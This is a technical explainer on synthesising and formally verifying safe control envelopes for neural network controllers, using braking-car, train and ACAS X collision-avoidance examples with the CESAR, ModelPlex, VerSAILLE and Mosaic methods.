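Symbolic execution turns a game without loops into such a formula, one step at a time. It replaces an assigned variable with its new value. It joins the conditions for the opponent's options with "and", because the controller must be able to win either way, and those for the controller's own options with "or". If a differential equation has a simple solution, symbolic execution replaces the equation with that solution and adds "for all times t". An algorithm called quantifier elimination then finds an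 equivalent formula without t.

Symbolic execution would unroll loops forever, so CESAR replaces the game with a refinement, which is easier to solve but at least as hard for the controller to win. Any state from which the controller wins the refinement is also a winning state in the original game, so the resulting invariant is safe, though it may leave out some states from which the controller could win the original.

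In the simplest refinement, the controller picks one action and keeps it forever. This removes the loop if repeating the action has no further effect, as when the action sets the acceleration to a constant. All the cycles then merge into one uninterrupted motion.

For the earlier train example, with position p, speed v and stopping point e, braking forever at rate B is safe when

e − p − vt + Bt²/2 > 0 for all t from 0 to v/B.

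The left-hand side is smallest when the train stops, at t = v/B, so eliminating t gives

e − p > v²/(2B).

Accelerating forever eventually takes any train past e, so this condition is the whole invariant. For the acceleration guard, CESAR runs one cycle at acceleration A and requires the train to remain in the invariant:

e − p − vt − At²/2 > (v + At)²/(2B) for all t from 0 to T.

As t grows, the left-hand side falls and the right-hand side rises, so only t = T matters. This gives the guard quoted earlier:

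e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

Braking keeps the train's margin constant, as it does for the car, so the braking guard is "true".

For a train at 20 m/s with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the stopping distance is 200 m, and the train may accelerate only if more than 230.4 m remain. It must brake if the remaining distance is between these two values. CESAR leaves A, B and T as symbols, so the same formulas apply to trains with other brakes and engines.

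The example network can choose any braking rate from 0 to 5, whereas CESAR's sketch has a finite list of actions. The invariant is still useful because if we leave u as a symbol when calculating the braking car's guard, we get the general condition on u from the first section.

### Systems that must switch between actions

The best action may depend on the state. In one of CESAR's examples, a sled slides towards a wall and can swerve left or right. The invariant consists of the states from which the sled can avoid the wall by swerving left forever or by swerving right forever.

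In other systems, no single action is enough to keep the system safe. For example, suppose a robot moves through a corridor at constant speed V and can only go left or down. The horizontal part of the corridor leads to a junction of width 2R, where a vertical part begins, and ends at a wall just beyond the junction. A robot in the vertical part can go down forever, but a robot to the right of the junction must first go left and then turn down in the junction.

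CESAR handles this by letting the controller switch actions a limited number of times before it settles on one. The controller chooses when to switch but may have to wait up to T longer before it can act. The robot travels up to VT in this time, so the controller is certain to be able to act inside the junction only if VT < 2R. In that case, CESAR adds the horizontal part to the invariant, except for the dead end. Allowing a second switch adds no further states. Kabra and colleagues prove that if allowing one more switch adds no states, allowing any larger finite number adds none.

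A power station in the same test set needs to switch modes twice. It must deliver a quota of energy by a deadline without running out of stored energy. Charging forever is safe only after the station has met its quota, and distributing power forever would empty the store. If the station starts with too little energy, it has to charge, distribute and then charge again.

A car on a circular track that must keep a constant speed would have to switch forever, so this method would miss its safe states. Kabra and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for a fallback controller, which usually has to bring the system to a safe stop.

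### Proving that no better envelope exists

Proving an invariant optimal requires showing that the opponent can force a violation from every state outside it. CESAR builds up a set of such losing states. If this set and the invariant together cover every state the assumptions allow, the invariant can't be larger.

Working backwards from a violation one cycle at a time is not always enough, because a train that starts too close to e at high speed may take arbitrarily many cycles to get there. Kabra and colleagues therefore compare two copies of the train from the same starting state, one that always brakes and one that may do anything. If the braking copy always has at least as much distance left, braking is the best action, so when braking cannot prevent a violation, no other action can.

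The table gives results for all eight test systems, with synthesis times averaged over five runs on a laptop. KeYmaera X checked every solution independently.

| System | Task | Synthesis | Check | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | stop before a given point | 14 s | 9 s | yes |
| sled | swerve around a wall | 20 s | 8 s | yes |
| intersection | cross before the red light or stop short | 49 s | 44 s | yes |
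| parachute | keep the falling speed below a limit | 46 s | 8 s | not shown |
| steered robot | avoid a single point | 26 s | 9 s | not shown |
| coolant | absorb enough heat without discharging too much coolant | 49 s | 20 s | yes |
| corridor | turn before the dead end | 20 s | 8 s | yes |
| power station | meet a quota without emptying the store | 26 s | 17 s | yes |

The synthesis was automatic, but the optimality tests were done by hand. Quantifier elimination limits the size of the problems CESAR can solve, because its running time can grow doubly exponentially. CESAR simplifies formulas between steps to keep them small. Without this simplification, one system that took 26 seconds would have exceeded a 20-minute limit.

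Ordinary algebra cannot exactly express the motions of the parachute and the steered robot. For these, CESAR uses another tool, Pegasus, to find conditions that the motion preserves. For the parachute, Pegasus found that someone falling no faster than their terminal speed never exceeds it. The resulting envelope is safe but too strict. Suppose the speed limit is 7 m/s, free fall would exceed it, and the terminal speed with an open parachute is 5 m/s. Someone falling at 6 m/s could open the parachute and slow down, but the envelope excludes this state. The steered robot's invariant contains every state except a collision, so it can't be larger. But its guards sometimes forbid a turn because the obstacle lies on the circle ahead, even if the robot could change course before reaching it.

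### Games with a real opponent

In CESAR, the opponent only controls timing. Kabra and colleagues' 2025 paper extends synthesis to all games in differential game logic. The opponent can now act on the system, as when the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controller can choose from a continuous range of commands. The goal can include reaching a target as well as avoiding danger. The players in this logic are named Angel and Demon, and the controller is Demon in CESAR but Angel in the newer paper.

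The solution is a permissive winning policy, a set of allowed moves for each situation with which the controller wins whichever of them it picks. Kabra and colleagues represent the policy with a subvalue map. The map gives each part of the game a formula describing states from which the controller can win the rest. For the braking car, one cycle could have this map at closing speeds of at least 5 m/s:

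| Point in the cycle | Formula |
|---|---|
| before the controller sets u | p > w²/10 |
| after it sets u, before the car moves | p − w + u/2 > (w − u)²/10 |
| at the end of the cycle | p > w²/10 |

The controller may choose any u that makes the middle formula true, so this formula is the output condition Q.

A map can have gaps even if every formula in it describes only winning states. For example, if the middle formula allowed only safe coasting, the map would have the same gap at p = 60 and w = 20 as the coasting-only envelope.

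An inductive subvalue map rules this out with a condition for each kind of step:

| Step | What the formula for the step must guarantee |
|---|---|
| the controller chooses between a and b | the formula for a or the formula for b |
| the opponent chooses between a and b | both formulas |
| a, then b | the formula for a, with every permitted play of a ending in the formula for b |
| the opponent decides how often a repeats | the goal and the formula for a, with every permitted play of a ending in the loop's own formula |
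| the controller decides how often a repeats | a way to reach the goal after finitely many permitted repetitions, with every permitted play of a ending in the loop's own formula |

The last condition prevents the controller from getting trapped in a loop where it always has a permitted move but never reaches its goal. Kabra and colleagues prove that if a controller starts in a suitable state and follows an inductive map, it always has a permitted move and can still win with permitted moves.

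Every game has a most permissive inductive map, which assigns each part of the game its exact set of winning states. As with CESAR's I*, these sets are defined by games, and in general no algorithm can decide whether a state belongs to one of them. The synthesis method therefore uses only quantifier-free formulas, which a computer can check in polynomial time. It works backwards from the goal. At each loop it guesses an invariant, often by replacing the loop with a simpler game, and checks the guess after working through the loop's body. A poor guess can slow the synthesis or make the map stricter than necessary, but it can't make the map unsafe.

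The method can also compute a map for the opponent with the opposite goal. If the two maps together cover every state at every step, both are optimal.

Kabra and colleagues tested the method on five new problems that CESAR could not solve:

| Problem | What is new | Time |
|---|---|---|
| train that decides when to act | the controller picks the moment to intervene | 23 s |
| endless track | the vehicle must keep changing direction forever | 233 s |
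| surgical robot | the controller damps the surgeon's force by any non-negative factor | 168 s |
| highway driving | the car ahead may brake suddenly | 91 s |
| robot with a destination | it must reach a target and avoid danger | 21 s |

In the first of these problems, a controller that chooses when to intervene could win by intervening infinitely often within a finite time, so that the danger never arrives. The model prevents this by requiring at least one unit of time to pass in each round.

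On CESAR's eight test systems, the two tools took similar times. In a test where a quadcopter had to get past randomly placed obstacles to a safe zone, an older tool, NYCS, solved all 25 layouts. The new method solved 17 and timed out after 20 minutes on the other 8. But NYCS needs a number for every constant, so it could not solve CESAR's test systems or the five new problems, which leave constants such as the braking rate as symbols.

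### Certifying a set computed numerically

Control engineers have fast numerical methods for finding invariants. These methods use floating-point arithmetic and unverified, highly optimised code, so a rounding error or a bug could produce an unsafe envelope. Hellwig and colleagues generate a candidate envelope with such a program, then certify it with KeYmaera X.

The program looks for a robust control invariant set, which is a set of states with an envelope that brings the system back into the set after each full sampling period, keeps it safe in between, and respects the actuator's limits. The system may leave the set between samples as long as it stays safe.

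Both the set and the envelope are zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, which form the columns of a matrix G. It contains all points

c + Gλ, with every component of λ between −1 and 1.

In two dimensions, a zonotope with one horizontal and one vertical generator is a rectangle, and adding a diagonal generator makes it a hexagon. The envelope is a zonotope over states and commands together, so the permitted commands depend on the state.

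After computing the zonotope, the pipeline converts its numbers to exact fractions. A proof rule then reduces safety for unlimited time to two claims about a single period: that the system stays safe throughout the period, and that a permitted command exists at its end.

To prove these claims, KeYmaera X encloses the motion in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in time and the starting state with proved error bounds. A further step replaces the polynomial with its linear part and adds a bound on everything left out, which gives a zonotope containing every state the system can reach. The last step is to prove that this zonotope lies inside the invariant set or the safe region.

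With ten to twenty generators, general quantifier elimination is too slow for this last step. Hellwig and colleagues use a witness instead, a set of numbers that is hard to find but easy to check. A zonotope with centre c and generators G lies inside one with centre b and generators H if there are a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

HΓ = G,  Hβ = b − c,

and the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together add up to at most 1. In one dimension, take the interval from −1 to 3, with centre 1 and generator 2, and the interval from −4 to 4, with centre 0 and generator 4. Then Γ = 0.5 and β = −0.25, whose absolute values add up to 0.75, so the smaller interval lies inside the larger one.

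A linear program finds the witness quickly in floating-point arithmetic, but because of rounding, the witness may not satisfy the equations exactly. The proof rule therefore allows a small error in HΓ = G and lowers the limit of 1 to compensate. KeYmaera X only has to check the resulting fractions.

Hellwig and colleagues applied the pipeline to two systems with a sampling period of 0.1. One is a 1 kg mass that a force of up to 1 N moves along a line. Its position must stay within 1 m of the centre, and its speed must not exceed 1 m/s. The other is a nonlinear model of a jet engine, whose mass flow and pressure rise must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The Taylor model for the mass is very accurate, with an error in position of about 10⁻⁷ m after one period. For the engine, the error in mass flow can reach about 0.029, roughly a seventh of the limit.

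Neither case study is a complete formal proof. Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containment by looking at plots of the sets, although their witness rule could prove it. The numerical program also included disturbances, but the printed Taylor models don't. A disturbance could move the mass by about 0.01 m in one period, which is 100,000 times the stated error.

### What each method requires

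The three methods suit different problems:

| | CESAR | Hybrid games | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | a sketch with a list of actions | a game with moves for both players | equations, limits and a sampling period |
| constants | symbols | symbols | numbers |
| motion | exact if algebra can express the solution, otherwise approximate | the same | polynomial with error bounds |
| timing | any interval up to T | any timing the game describes | a fixed period |
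| software to trust | KeYmaera X and its arithmetic solver | the synthesis program and its algebra software | KeYmaera X and its arithmetic solver |
| work left for people | proving optimality | adding rules for unfamiliar loops | converting the results and completing the containment proof |

Whichever method they use, engineers must also trust the equations of motion, because a perfect proof about the wrong brakes doesn't protect the car.

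CESAR and the hybrid-game method produce formulas that people can inspect, but quantifier elimination limits both methods to fairly small problems. For this reason, Kabra and colleagues chose examples with difficult control decisions and fairly simple motion. Zonotopes should work better with many state variables, but both of Hellwig and colleagues' case studies have only two, and they report no running times. Experts can also derive an envelope by hand, as Jeannin and colleagues did for aircraft collision avoidance.

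### Permissive and strict envelopes

An envelope that permits only full braking is safe but useless. It has the largest possible invariant and permits a command in every state of that invariant, but it requires full braking even when the gap is 1,000 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s. Permissiveness therefore depends on the guards as well as the invariant. A larger invariant makes more commands acceptable, because a command only has to keep the system inside the invariant.

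None of the three papers checks a neural network against its envelopes, but the braking car shows how an envelope that is too strict can cause a network to fail such a check. Suppose an engineer assumes that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² instead of 5. The invariant shrinks to p > w²/6, and at a closing speed of 30 m/s, coasting for a second requires a gap of more than 180 m instead of 120 m. The example network coasts from 150 m at this speed, so it fails the check against the stricter envelope. If the brakes do deliver 5 m/s², coasting from 150 m is safe, since the car has 120 m left after a second and needs only 90 m to stop. For closing speeds from 14 to 36 m/s, every command the network gives inside the original invariant is acceptable. Retraining it to satisfy the stricter envelope would make the car brake earlier than necessary.

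A short list of actions can cause the same problem. An envelope that lists only coasting and full braking would reject the network's safe braking rate of 3 m/s² at p = 70 and w = 20. Leaving u as a symbol, as in the calculation above, avoids this. Zonotopes lose permissiveness because their flat sides and symmetry about their centre keep them from following the curved boundary p = w²/10 exactly, so they must leave out some safe states.

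However, the most permissive envelope has no safety margin. At p = 60.1 and w = 20, it allows the car to coast for a second, leaving 40.1 m when the car needs 40 m to stop. If the brakes are slightly weaker than modeled, the car crashes. An engineer who expects wet roads may have good reason to assume braking of 3 m/s². If the brakes are that weak, the stricter envelope correctly rejects the network, because after coasting for a second from 150 m at 30 m/s, the car would have 120 m left and need 150 m to stop.

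## Turning an envelope into a condition on the network

A safe envelope guarantees safety for every controller that stays inside it, so we must still show that a given network does. Network verifiers can't check this directly, because an envelope is a program with choices and tests, and verifiers only accept conditions on inputs and outputs. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, solves this by using an older method, ModelPlex, to turn the envelope into a controller monitor. It then checks the network against the monitor in all relevant states at once.

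### How ModelPlex builds the monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, set out to check a running system against its verified model. They write x for a variable's value before a step and x⁺ for its value afterwards, so a monitor is a formula over old and new values. In their example, a controller sets the flow f into a water tank with level x and capacity m, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. The monitor is

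−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε.

If the tank has room for 2 litres and ε = 4 s, the controller may let in at most half a litre per second. The lower limit is the capacity of the drain. If the controller opens the inlet when the tank is full, the monitor rejects that decision before the water rises. Checking only the tank's invariant, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, would miss the error, because the invariant still holds just after the inlet opens.

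To derive such a formula, ModelPlex uses the diamond ⟨a⟩P, the counterpart of the box. It is true if at least one run of a ends in a state where P is true. If ctrl is the envelope and u the command, the derivation starts from

`⟨ctrl⟩ (u = u⁺)`

This formula is true exactly when the envelope could have chosen u⁺ in the current state. It still contains a program, which ModelPlex removes piece by piece:

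| Formula | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `⟨a ∪ b⟩P` | ⟨a⟩P or ⟨b⟩P |
| `⟨a; b⟩P` | ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩P |
| `⟨?H⟩P` | H and P |
| `⟨u := e⟩P` | P with e in place of u |
| `⟨u := *⟩P` | P for some value of u |

The last replacement introduces the quantifier "for some value of u", which ModelPlex can eliminate by substituting u⁺ for u, since the equation u = u⁺ fixes the value. A case `?P(x); u := *; ?Q(x,u)` becomes "P(x) and Q(x,u⁺)", and a choice among several cases becomes the requirement that at least one case's condition holds.

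If the derivation starts from the whole control loop instead of the envelope alone, ModelPlex needs two more rules. The first replaces the loop with a single pass, which is one of the loop's possible runs. The second skips the motion by letting the differential equation run for zero seconds. This is allowed only if the equation's domain condition is true at that moment, so the monitor includes that condition.

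If a step passes the monitor, the envelope permits it. Each replacement is either equivalent to the formula before it or implies it, so if the monitor is true for an old state and a new command, ⟨ctrl⟩(u = u⁺) is also true. By the definition of the diamond, the envelope then has a run that starts in the old state and ends with u equal to u⁺. Because the envelope changes only u, this run ends in exactly the state that the real controller produced.

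If a replacement formula implies the earlier formula but is not equivalent to it, the monitor may reject a step that the envelope permits. This is safe but stricter than necessary. Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always construct a monitor if the model has no nested loops and its differential equations are solvable. KeYmaera X automatically generates both the monitor and a proof that it is correct.

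### The cruise control envelope

Teuber and colleagues demonstrate their method on adaptive cruise control, but their formulas mix two sign conventions for the acceleration a. In the equations of motion, the relative velocity v obeys v' = −a, and the envelope brakes with a = −B. The monitor and the conditions on the other commands use v' = a, and in the monitor a = B means full braking. Either convention works by itself, but if an engineer combined the motion from one with the monitor from the other, the monitor would always permit full acceleration towards the car in front. The formulas below keep the convention of the earlier sections, in which w is the closing speed, a positive u means braking, and w' = −u.

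The envelope has three options. B is the strongest braking, A the strongest acceleration, and T the longest time between two commands.

| Option | Command | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| full braking | u = B | none |
| coasting | u = 0 | C₀: p − wT > w²/(2B) |
| any other rate | −A ≤ u ≤ B | C₁: p − wT + uT²/2 > (w − uT)²/(2B), and one of w > uT, w < 0 or w² < 2up |

The first part of C₁ requires that an emergency stop still be possible after T seconds. The second part, which deals with low speeds, is true if the gap is still shrinking at the end of the interval, if it was already widening at the start, or if the cars don't touch when the closing speed reaches zero. In the earlier example with p = 0.15, w = 1 and u = 2.5, all three alternatives are false, so the envelope rejects the command.

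C₁ is also false when w and u are both zero. A car that keeps a constant distance from the one in front is still allowed to continue, because C₀ is true for any positive gap and the coasting option permits the command.

As printed, the paper's invariant is p > 0 and p ≥ w²/(2B). This allows the gap to equal the stopping distance, in which case full braking ends with a gap of zero and violates the safety condition p > 0. The strict version, p > w²/(2B), avoids this problem and matches the invariant used so far. Both versions exclude some harmless states in which the gap is small but widening quickly.

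ModelPlex turns the three options into this monitor:

`u = B ∨ (u = 0 ∧ C₀) ∨ (−A ≤ u ≤ B ∧ C₁)`

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and u is the new command.

### A program that mirrors the network

The theorem about the network needs a hybrid program for the loop with the network in it. The first section wrote the network's step as u := nn(x), but dL has no built-in construct for neural networks. Teuber and colleagues therefore define a program that behaves identically to the network, which they call its nondeterministic mirror:

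`mirror = ( u⁺ := *; ?κ(x,u⁺); u := u⁺ )`

The formula κ is true exactly when u⁺ is the network's output for x. The program picks any value for u⁺, discards the run unless κ is true, and then issues u⁺ as the command.

Such a formula exists because one can describe a network neuron by neuron. For the example network, κ is true if there are numbers h₁ and h₂ for which all of these conditions hold:

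- h₁ = 0.5w − 0.1p if that value is at least zero, and h₁ = 0 otherwise;
- h₂ = 5 − h₁ if that value is at least zero, and h₂ = 0 otherwise;
- u⁺ = 5 − h₂.

At p = 11 and w = 10, they give h₁ = 3.9, h₂ = 1.1 and u⁺ = 3.9.

A test can make a bad controller look safe by discarding the controller's runs, as the coasting envelope did. The mirror avoids this because a network returns a command for every input, so κ is true for some u⁺ in every state and the program always has a run. The mirror's purpose is to give the theorem a precise meaning, and engineers never need to load the mirror of a large network into a theorem prover.

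### The theorem and its proof

VerSAILLE starts from a proved formula Init → [(ctrl; plant)*] Safe, an invariant I for that loop, and a controller monitor M for ctrl. It combines them into a query for a network verifier:

`I(x) ∧ ¬M(x, nn(x))`

The symbol ¬ means "not", so an input satisfies the query if it lies in the invariant and the monitor rejects the network's command there. For cruise control, the query is

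`p > w²/(2B) ∧ ¬( u = B ∨ (u = 0 ∧ C₀) ∨ (−A ≤ u ≤ B ∧ C₁) )`

with u = nn(p,w).

The theorem is that if a sound verifier reports that no input satisfies the query, then

`Init → [(mirror; plant)*] Safe`

is valid. In other words, the loop with the network in place of the envelope is safe for any number of cycles, although the verifier has examined only the network's inputs and outputs.

The proof shows, by induction on the number of cycles, that the network's loop reaches only states that the envelope's loop can also reach.

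1. Before the first cycle, the system is in a starting state. This state satisfies I and Safe, and the envelope's loop can reach it by running zero times.
2. Suppose that after n cycles the system is in a state s that satisfies I and that the envelope's loop can also reach.
3. The network returns a command u for s. Since s satisfies I and no input satisfies the query, M is true for s and u.
4. Because M is a correct monitor, the envelope has a run from s that chooses the same u.
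5. Both loops contain the same plant, so the envelope's loop can also reach any state that the motion leads to.
6. The proof about the envelope covers that state, so it satisfies I and Safe. This completes cycle n + 1, and the argument repeats from step 2.

This is the earlier three-step argument without the extracted envelope. If a verifier can handle the query, it compares the network with the safe envelope directly, so the proof can no longer fail because the description of the network is too coarse.

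### Why the check stops at the invariant

The induction never applies step 3 to a state outside I, so the network's commands there don't matter.

The monitor's output is also meaningless outside the invariant. The monitor accepts full braking everywhere, even at p = 30 and w = 20, where a collision is already unavoidable. At p = 5 and w = 10, the network brakes at 4.5 m/s² and the monitor rejects the command, although even full braking would not prevent a collision. A check over all states would report many such rejections and could reject a network that is safe in every state where safety is possible.

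Teuber and colleagues prove a slightly more general theorem, in which I can be replaced by any condition that holds in every state the envelope's loop can reach. The proof still works with a looser condition, but the check becomes harder to pass. If the condition excludes a reachable state, step 3 fails.

### A network that fails the check

For the braking car, B is 5, T is 1 and A is 0, because the car can only brake or coast. At closing speeds of at least 5 m/s, the query reduces to three inequalities:

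p > w²/10,  u < 5,  p − w + u/2 ≤ (w − u)²/10.

The state p = 11, w = 10 satisfies all of them. The stopping distance is 10 m, so the state lies in the invariant, and full braking would stop the car with 1 m to spare. The network brakes at only 3.9 m/s². One second later, the gap is 11 − 10 + 1.95 = 2.95 m and the closing speed is 6.1 m/s. The stopping distance is now 3.72 m, so even full braking can no longer prevent a collision.

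The fault occurs because the network brakes less as the closing speed falls. Near the edge of the invariant, only full braking is safe, but the network doesn't brake fully there at closing speeds below about 13.8 m/s. At w = 10, the fault affects every gap from just above 10 m to about 11.9 m.

The car can also run into this fault from a starting state that looks comfortable. The table follows it from p = 50 and w = 20, with a new command every second:

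| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Stopping distance | Network's braking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 32.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 4.25 m/s² |
| 2 s | 19.6 m | 10.75 m/s | 11.6 m | 3.41 m/s² |
| 3 s | 10.6 m | 7.34 m/s | 5.38 m | 2.61 m/s² |
| 4 s | 4.55 m | 4.73 m/s | 2.23 m | 1.91 m/s² |
| 5 s | 0.776 m | 2.82 m/s | 0.794 m | 1.33 m/s² |

The monitor accepts the first four commands and rejects the fifth, at 4 s. The cars collide about 0.3 s after the last row, at a closing speed of 2.4 m/s. A check of the starting state alone would have passed, as would the open-loop property "brake fully when the gap is at most 50 m and the closing speed is at least 20 m/s". The query exposes the fault because it covers every state in the invariant, including the slow states the car reaches only after several cycles.

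In this example, an input that satisfies the query reveals a real danger, because C₁ rejects only commands that can make a collision unavoidable. A stricter envelope could reject harmless commands, as in the last section, and a looser invariant could include states that the system never reaches. A failed check therefore does not by itself prove that the loop is unsafe.

### Value ranges

Networks learn from data that covers a limited range, and their output outside that range may be arbitrary. VerSAILLE therefore lets engineers set a lower and an upper limit for each variable. In the cruise control example, where B and A are both 100 and T is 0.1, the gap ranges from 0 to 100, the relative velocity from −200 to 200, and the command from −100 to 100.

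If R is the condition that all variables lie within their ranges, VerSAILLE adds a test after the motion:

`Init ∧ R → [(ctrl; plant; ?R)*] Safe`

The original proof about the envelope still applies because the extra test only removes runs. R is now true at the start of every cycle, so the verifier can add it to the invariant and ignore all states outside the ranges.

In return, engineers must assume that the real system stays within the ranges, because the formula covers a run only until the system leaves them. If the car falls more than 100 behind the one in front, it is in no immediate danger, but the theorem no longer limits what the network does. The network could then accelerate the car and bring it back within range too fast to stop. The velocity limits are less of a concern because the invariant already keeps the closing speed below about 141 when the gap is at most 100.

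The query assumes that the command lies between −100 and 100, so an output of 150 would not count as a violation. Engineers need to handle these limits separately, and they can rule out such outputs by adding clipping layers like those of Karg and Lucia.

A badly chosen range can make the result almost worthless. If closing speeds were limited to between 14 and 36 m/s, the example network would pass the check. But the car in the table slows below 14 m/s within two seconds, which takes it out of the range, so it would still crash even though the theorem was true. Ranges are therefore safest where physics or a separate proof shows that the system cannot leave them.

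### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies to feed-forward networks, which have no internal loops, with piecewise Noetherian activation functions. A function is Noetherian if it is a polynomial in a finite chain of smooth functions whose derivatives are polynomials in the inputs and the functions of the chain. The sigmoid σ, a smooth step from 0 to 1, is Noetherian because its derivative, σ(1 − σ), is a polynomial in σ. A piecewise Noetherian function can use different Noetherian functions in different regions, as ReLU does on either side of zero.

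| Activation functions | Examples | Theorem applies | Check proved decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| piecewise Noetherian | sigmoid, tanh, GELU | yes | no |
| piecewise polynomial | x² | yes | yes |
| piecewise linear | ReLU, leaky ReLU, max pooling | yes | yes |

Each row of the table includes the rows below it, so the "no" in the first row applies to functions that are not piecewise polynomial, such as the sigmoid. The theorem also requires the invariant and the monitor to be formulas of real arithmetic, built from polynomials, comparisons and logical operators.

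For piecewise polynomial networks, κ is also such a formula, so quantifier elimination can always decide whether I and κ together imply M. For a sigmoid network, a sound verifier that finds no violation still proves the loop safe, but Teuber and colleagues do not show that an algorithm can always decide the question.

Although the problem is decidable, general quantifier elimination is too slow to be practical here, because κ introduces at least one variable for every neuron. Network verifiers are much faster, but the standard ones accept only linear conditions. The cruise control query contains squares and products such as w² and up. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which breaks such a query into linear ones without losing exactness.

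## Checking the condition, and what the checks found

An ordinary network verifier takes a single region of inputs and a list of unwanted outputs, both described by linear inequalities. The cruise control query is nonlinear and nests "and", "or" and "not" freely, so different regions of states have different unwanted commands. Teuber and colleagues designed Mosaic to turn such a query into many ordinary ones and then remove the errors that the conversion introduces.

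### Replacing curves with lines

The braking car gives an example small enough to work through by hand. For closing speeds from 14 to 36 m/s, the query asks for a state and a command with

p > w²/10,  u < 5,  p − w + u/2 ≤ (w − u)²/10.

The example network never gives an unacceptable command in this range, so the check should end in a proof.

Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. Over this range of speeds,

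5w − 62.5 ≤ w²/10 ≤ 5w − 50.4.

The lower line touches the curve at w = 25, and the upper line joins the curve's two ends. Similarly, w − u lies between 9 and 36, so (w − u)²/10 is at most 4.5(w − u) − 32.4. Mosaic adds these bounds to the query and keeps the original inequalities, so the query still has the same solutions.

The lines come from OVERT, an existing algorithm that bounds a nonlinear function above and below with functions made of straight segments. With several variables, the result may contain the maximum of two linear functions, which a linear query cannot express directly. Teuber and colleagues derived a formula for a single linear function that lies above both. For the maximum of z and 0, with z between a and b, their formula gives b(z − a)/(b − a), the same upper line that verifiers use for an undecided ReLU.

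### Dividing the states into pieces

The two lines around w²/10 cut the states into three pieces:

| Piece | Inside the invariant? | Result of the linear check |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 5w − 62.5 | never | nothing to check |
| 5w − 62.5 < p ≤ 5w − 50.4 | in part | no violation, because the network brakes fully |
| p > 5w − 50.4 | always | possible violations |

For each piece, Mosaic gives the verifier only the linear inequalities. Leaving out the nonlinear ones at this stage can add false violations but cannot hide real ones.

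To find the pieces when there are more inequalities, Mosaic treats each one as a variable that is either true or false. A logic solver looks for combinations of values that make the whole query true, and an arithmetic solver discards combinations that no real numbers can produce. A standard solver of this type would send each complete combination to the verifier separately. Many combinations agree on the inputs and differ only in the commands they describe, so the verifier would analyse the same states repeatedly. Mosaic instead fixes the values for the linear input inequalities first, collects all compatible combinations of values for the others, and sends them to the verifier as one query.

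The pieces never overlap because Mosaic uses the same lines for every case of the query. Avoiding overlap would be hard if it approximated each case separately. Suppose one case requires p > w²/10 and another requires the opposite. If Mosaic loosened both conditions, the middle strip in the table would belong to both cases, and the verifier would search it twice. With many curved conditions, the duplicated work could grow exponentially. Using the same lines makes the strip a separate piece.

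### Testing the remaining regions exactly

In the third piece, the verifier finds a triangle of possible violations between p = 5w − 50 and p = 6w − 64.8, for closing speeds above 14.8 m/s. One state in the triangle is p = 52, w = 20, where the network brakes at 4.8 m/s². After one second, the gap is 34.4 m and the car needs 23.1 m to stop, so the command is acceptable. The verifier flags it because the linear bound overestimates the stopping distance as 36.0 m, which is longer than the gap.

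Checking this one state would not settle the matter, because another state in the triangle might contain a real fault. But the network is affine on the whole triangle, where u = 0.5w − 0.1p. Mosaic substitutes this expression into the original inequality, which becomes

0.95p − 0.75w ≤ (0.5w + 0.1p)²/10.

An exact solver can now search the triangle for a state that satisfies this inequality. There is none, so the network passes. If the range of speeds extended down to 10 m/s, the inequality would have a solution at the real fault from the last section (p = 11, w = 10), where the two sides are 2.95 and 3.72.

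If the linear check flags a possible violation in a region but the exact check finds none, the region is spurious and Mosaic discards it. If the exact check does find a violation, the region is a counterexample region. The procedure always ends with a correct answer because the network has finitely many affine regions and an algorithm can always decide whether polynomial inequalities have a solution. This makes it sound and complete for polynomial conditions on piecewise linear networks with bounded inputs and outputs.

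The size of the exact test does not depend on the size of the network, because after the substitution the test's only variables are the network's inputs, of which there are two for cruise control.

### The cost of completeness

Suppose the query has M inequalities and the network has N ReLUs and I inputs. In the worst case, the running time is of the order of

2^(M + N + 2^I),

compared with 2^(M + 2^(N + I)) for a general method that encodes the entire network in polynomial arithmetic. For an aircraft network with 270 ReLUs and three inputs, the exponent drops from M + 2²⁷³ to M + 278. The second number is still enormous, but real networks have far fewer affine regions than the worst case allows.

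Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V, with nnenum as the network verifier and the solvers PicoSAT and Z3 for logic and arithmetic. They counted how many cases each stage leaves:

| Query | Settings that satisfy the query's logic | Settings that are also possible in arithmetic | Queries after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| aircraft, after "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
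| aircraft, after "strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

The largest reduction in queries is from 39 trillion to about 19,000. The 39 trillion is an upper limit on what a simple rewriting tool might generate, and nobody ran a tool that generated so many. Most of the reduction comes from discarding impossible settings early, which took 78,500 calls to the arithmetic solver. Grouping the settings by piece reduces the number by a further factor of three to six, which is still useful because every remaining query requires an analysis of the network.

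### Aircraft collision avoidance

The largest case study concerns ACAS X, a collision avoidance system of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Julian and colleagues had trained networks for its vertical advice, which tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing so. Each network takes the aircraft's height relative to the intruder, its vertical speed, and the time until the two lose horizontal separation. It scores each of nine advisories, and the system chooses the one with the highest score. Each previous advisory has a separate network, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each.

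The envelope came from Jeannin and colleagues, who had proved it safe in dL. Teuber and colleagues restricted the check to intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times from 6 to 40 seconds. The queries contained up to 112 different inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep. Nine scores can appear in 362,880 orders, so N³V avoids going through them all by using a single condition for "this advisory has the highest score".

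| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | First violation found after | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 2 min | 49,428 |
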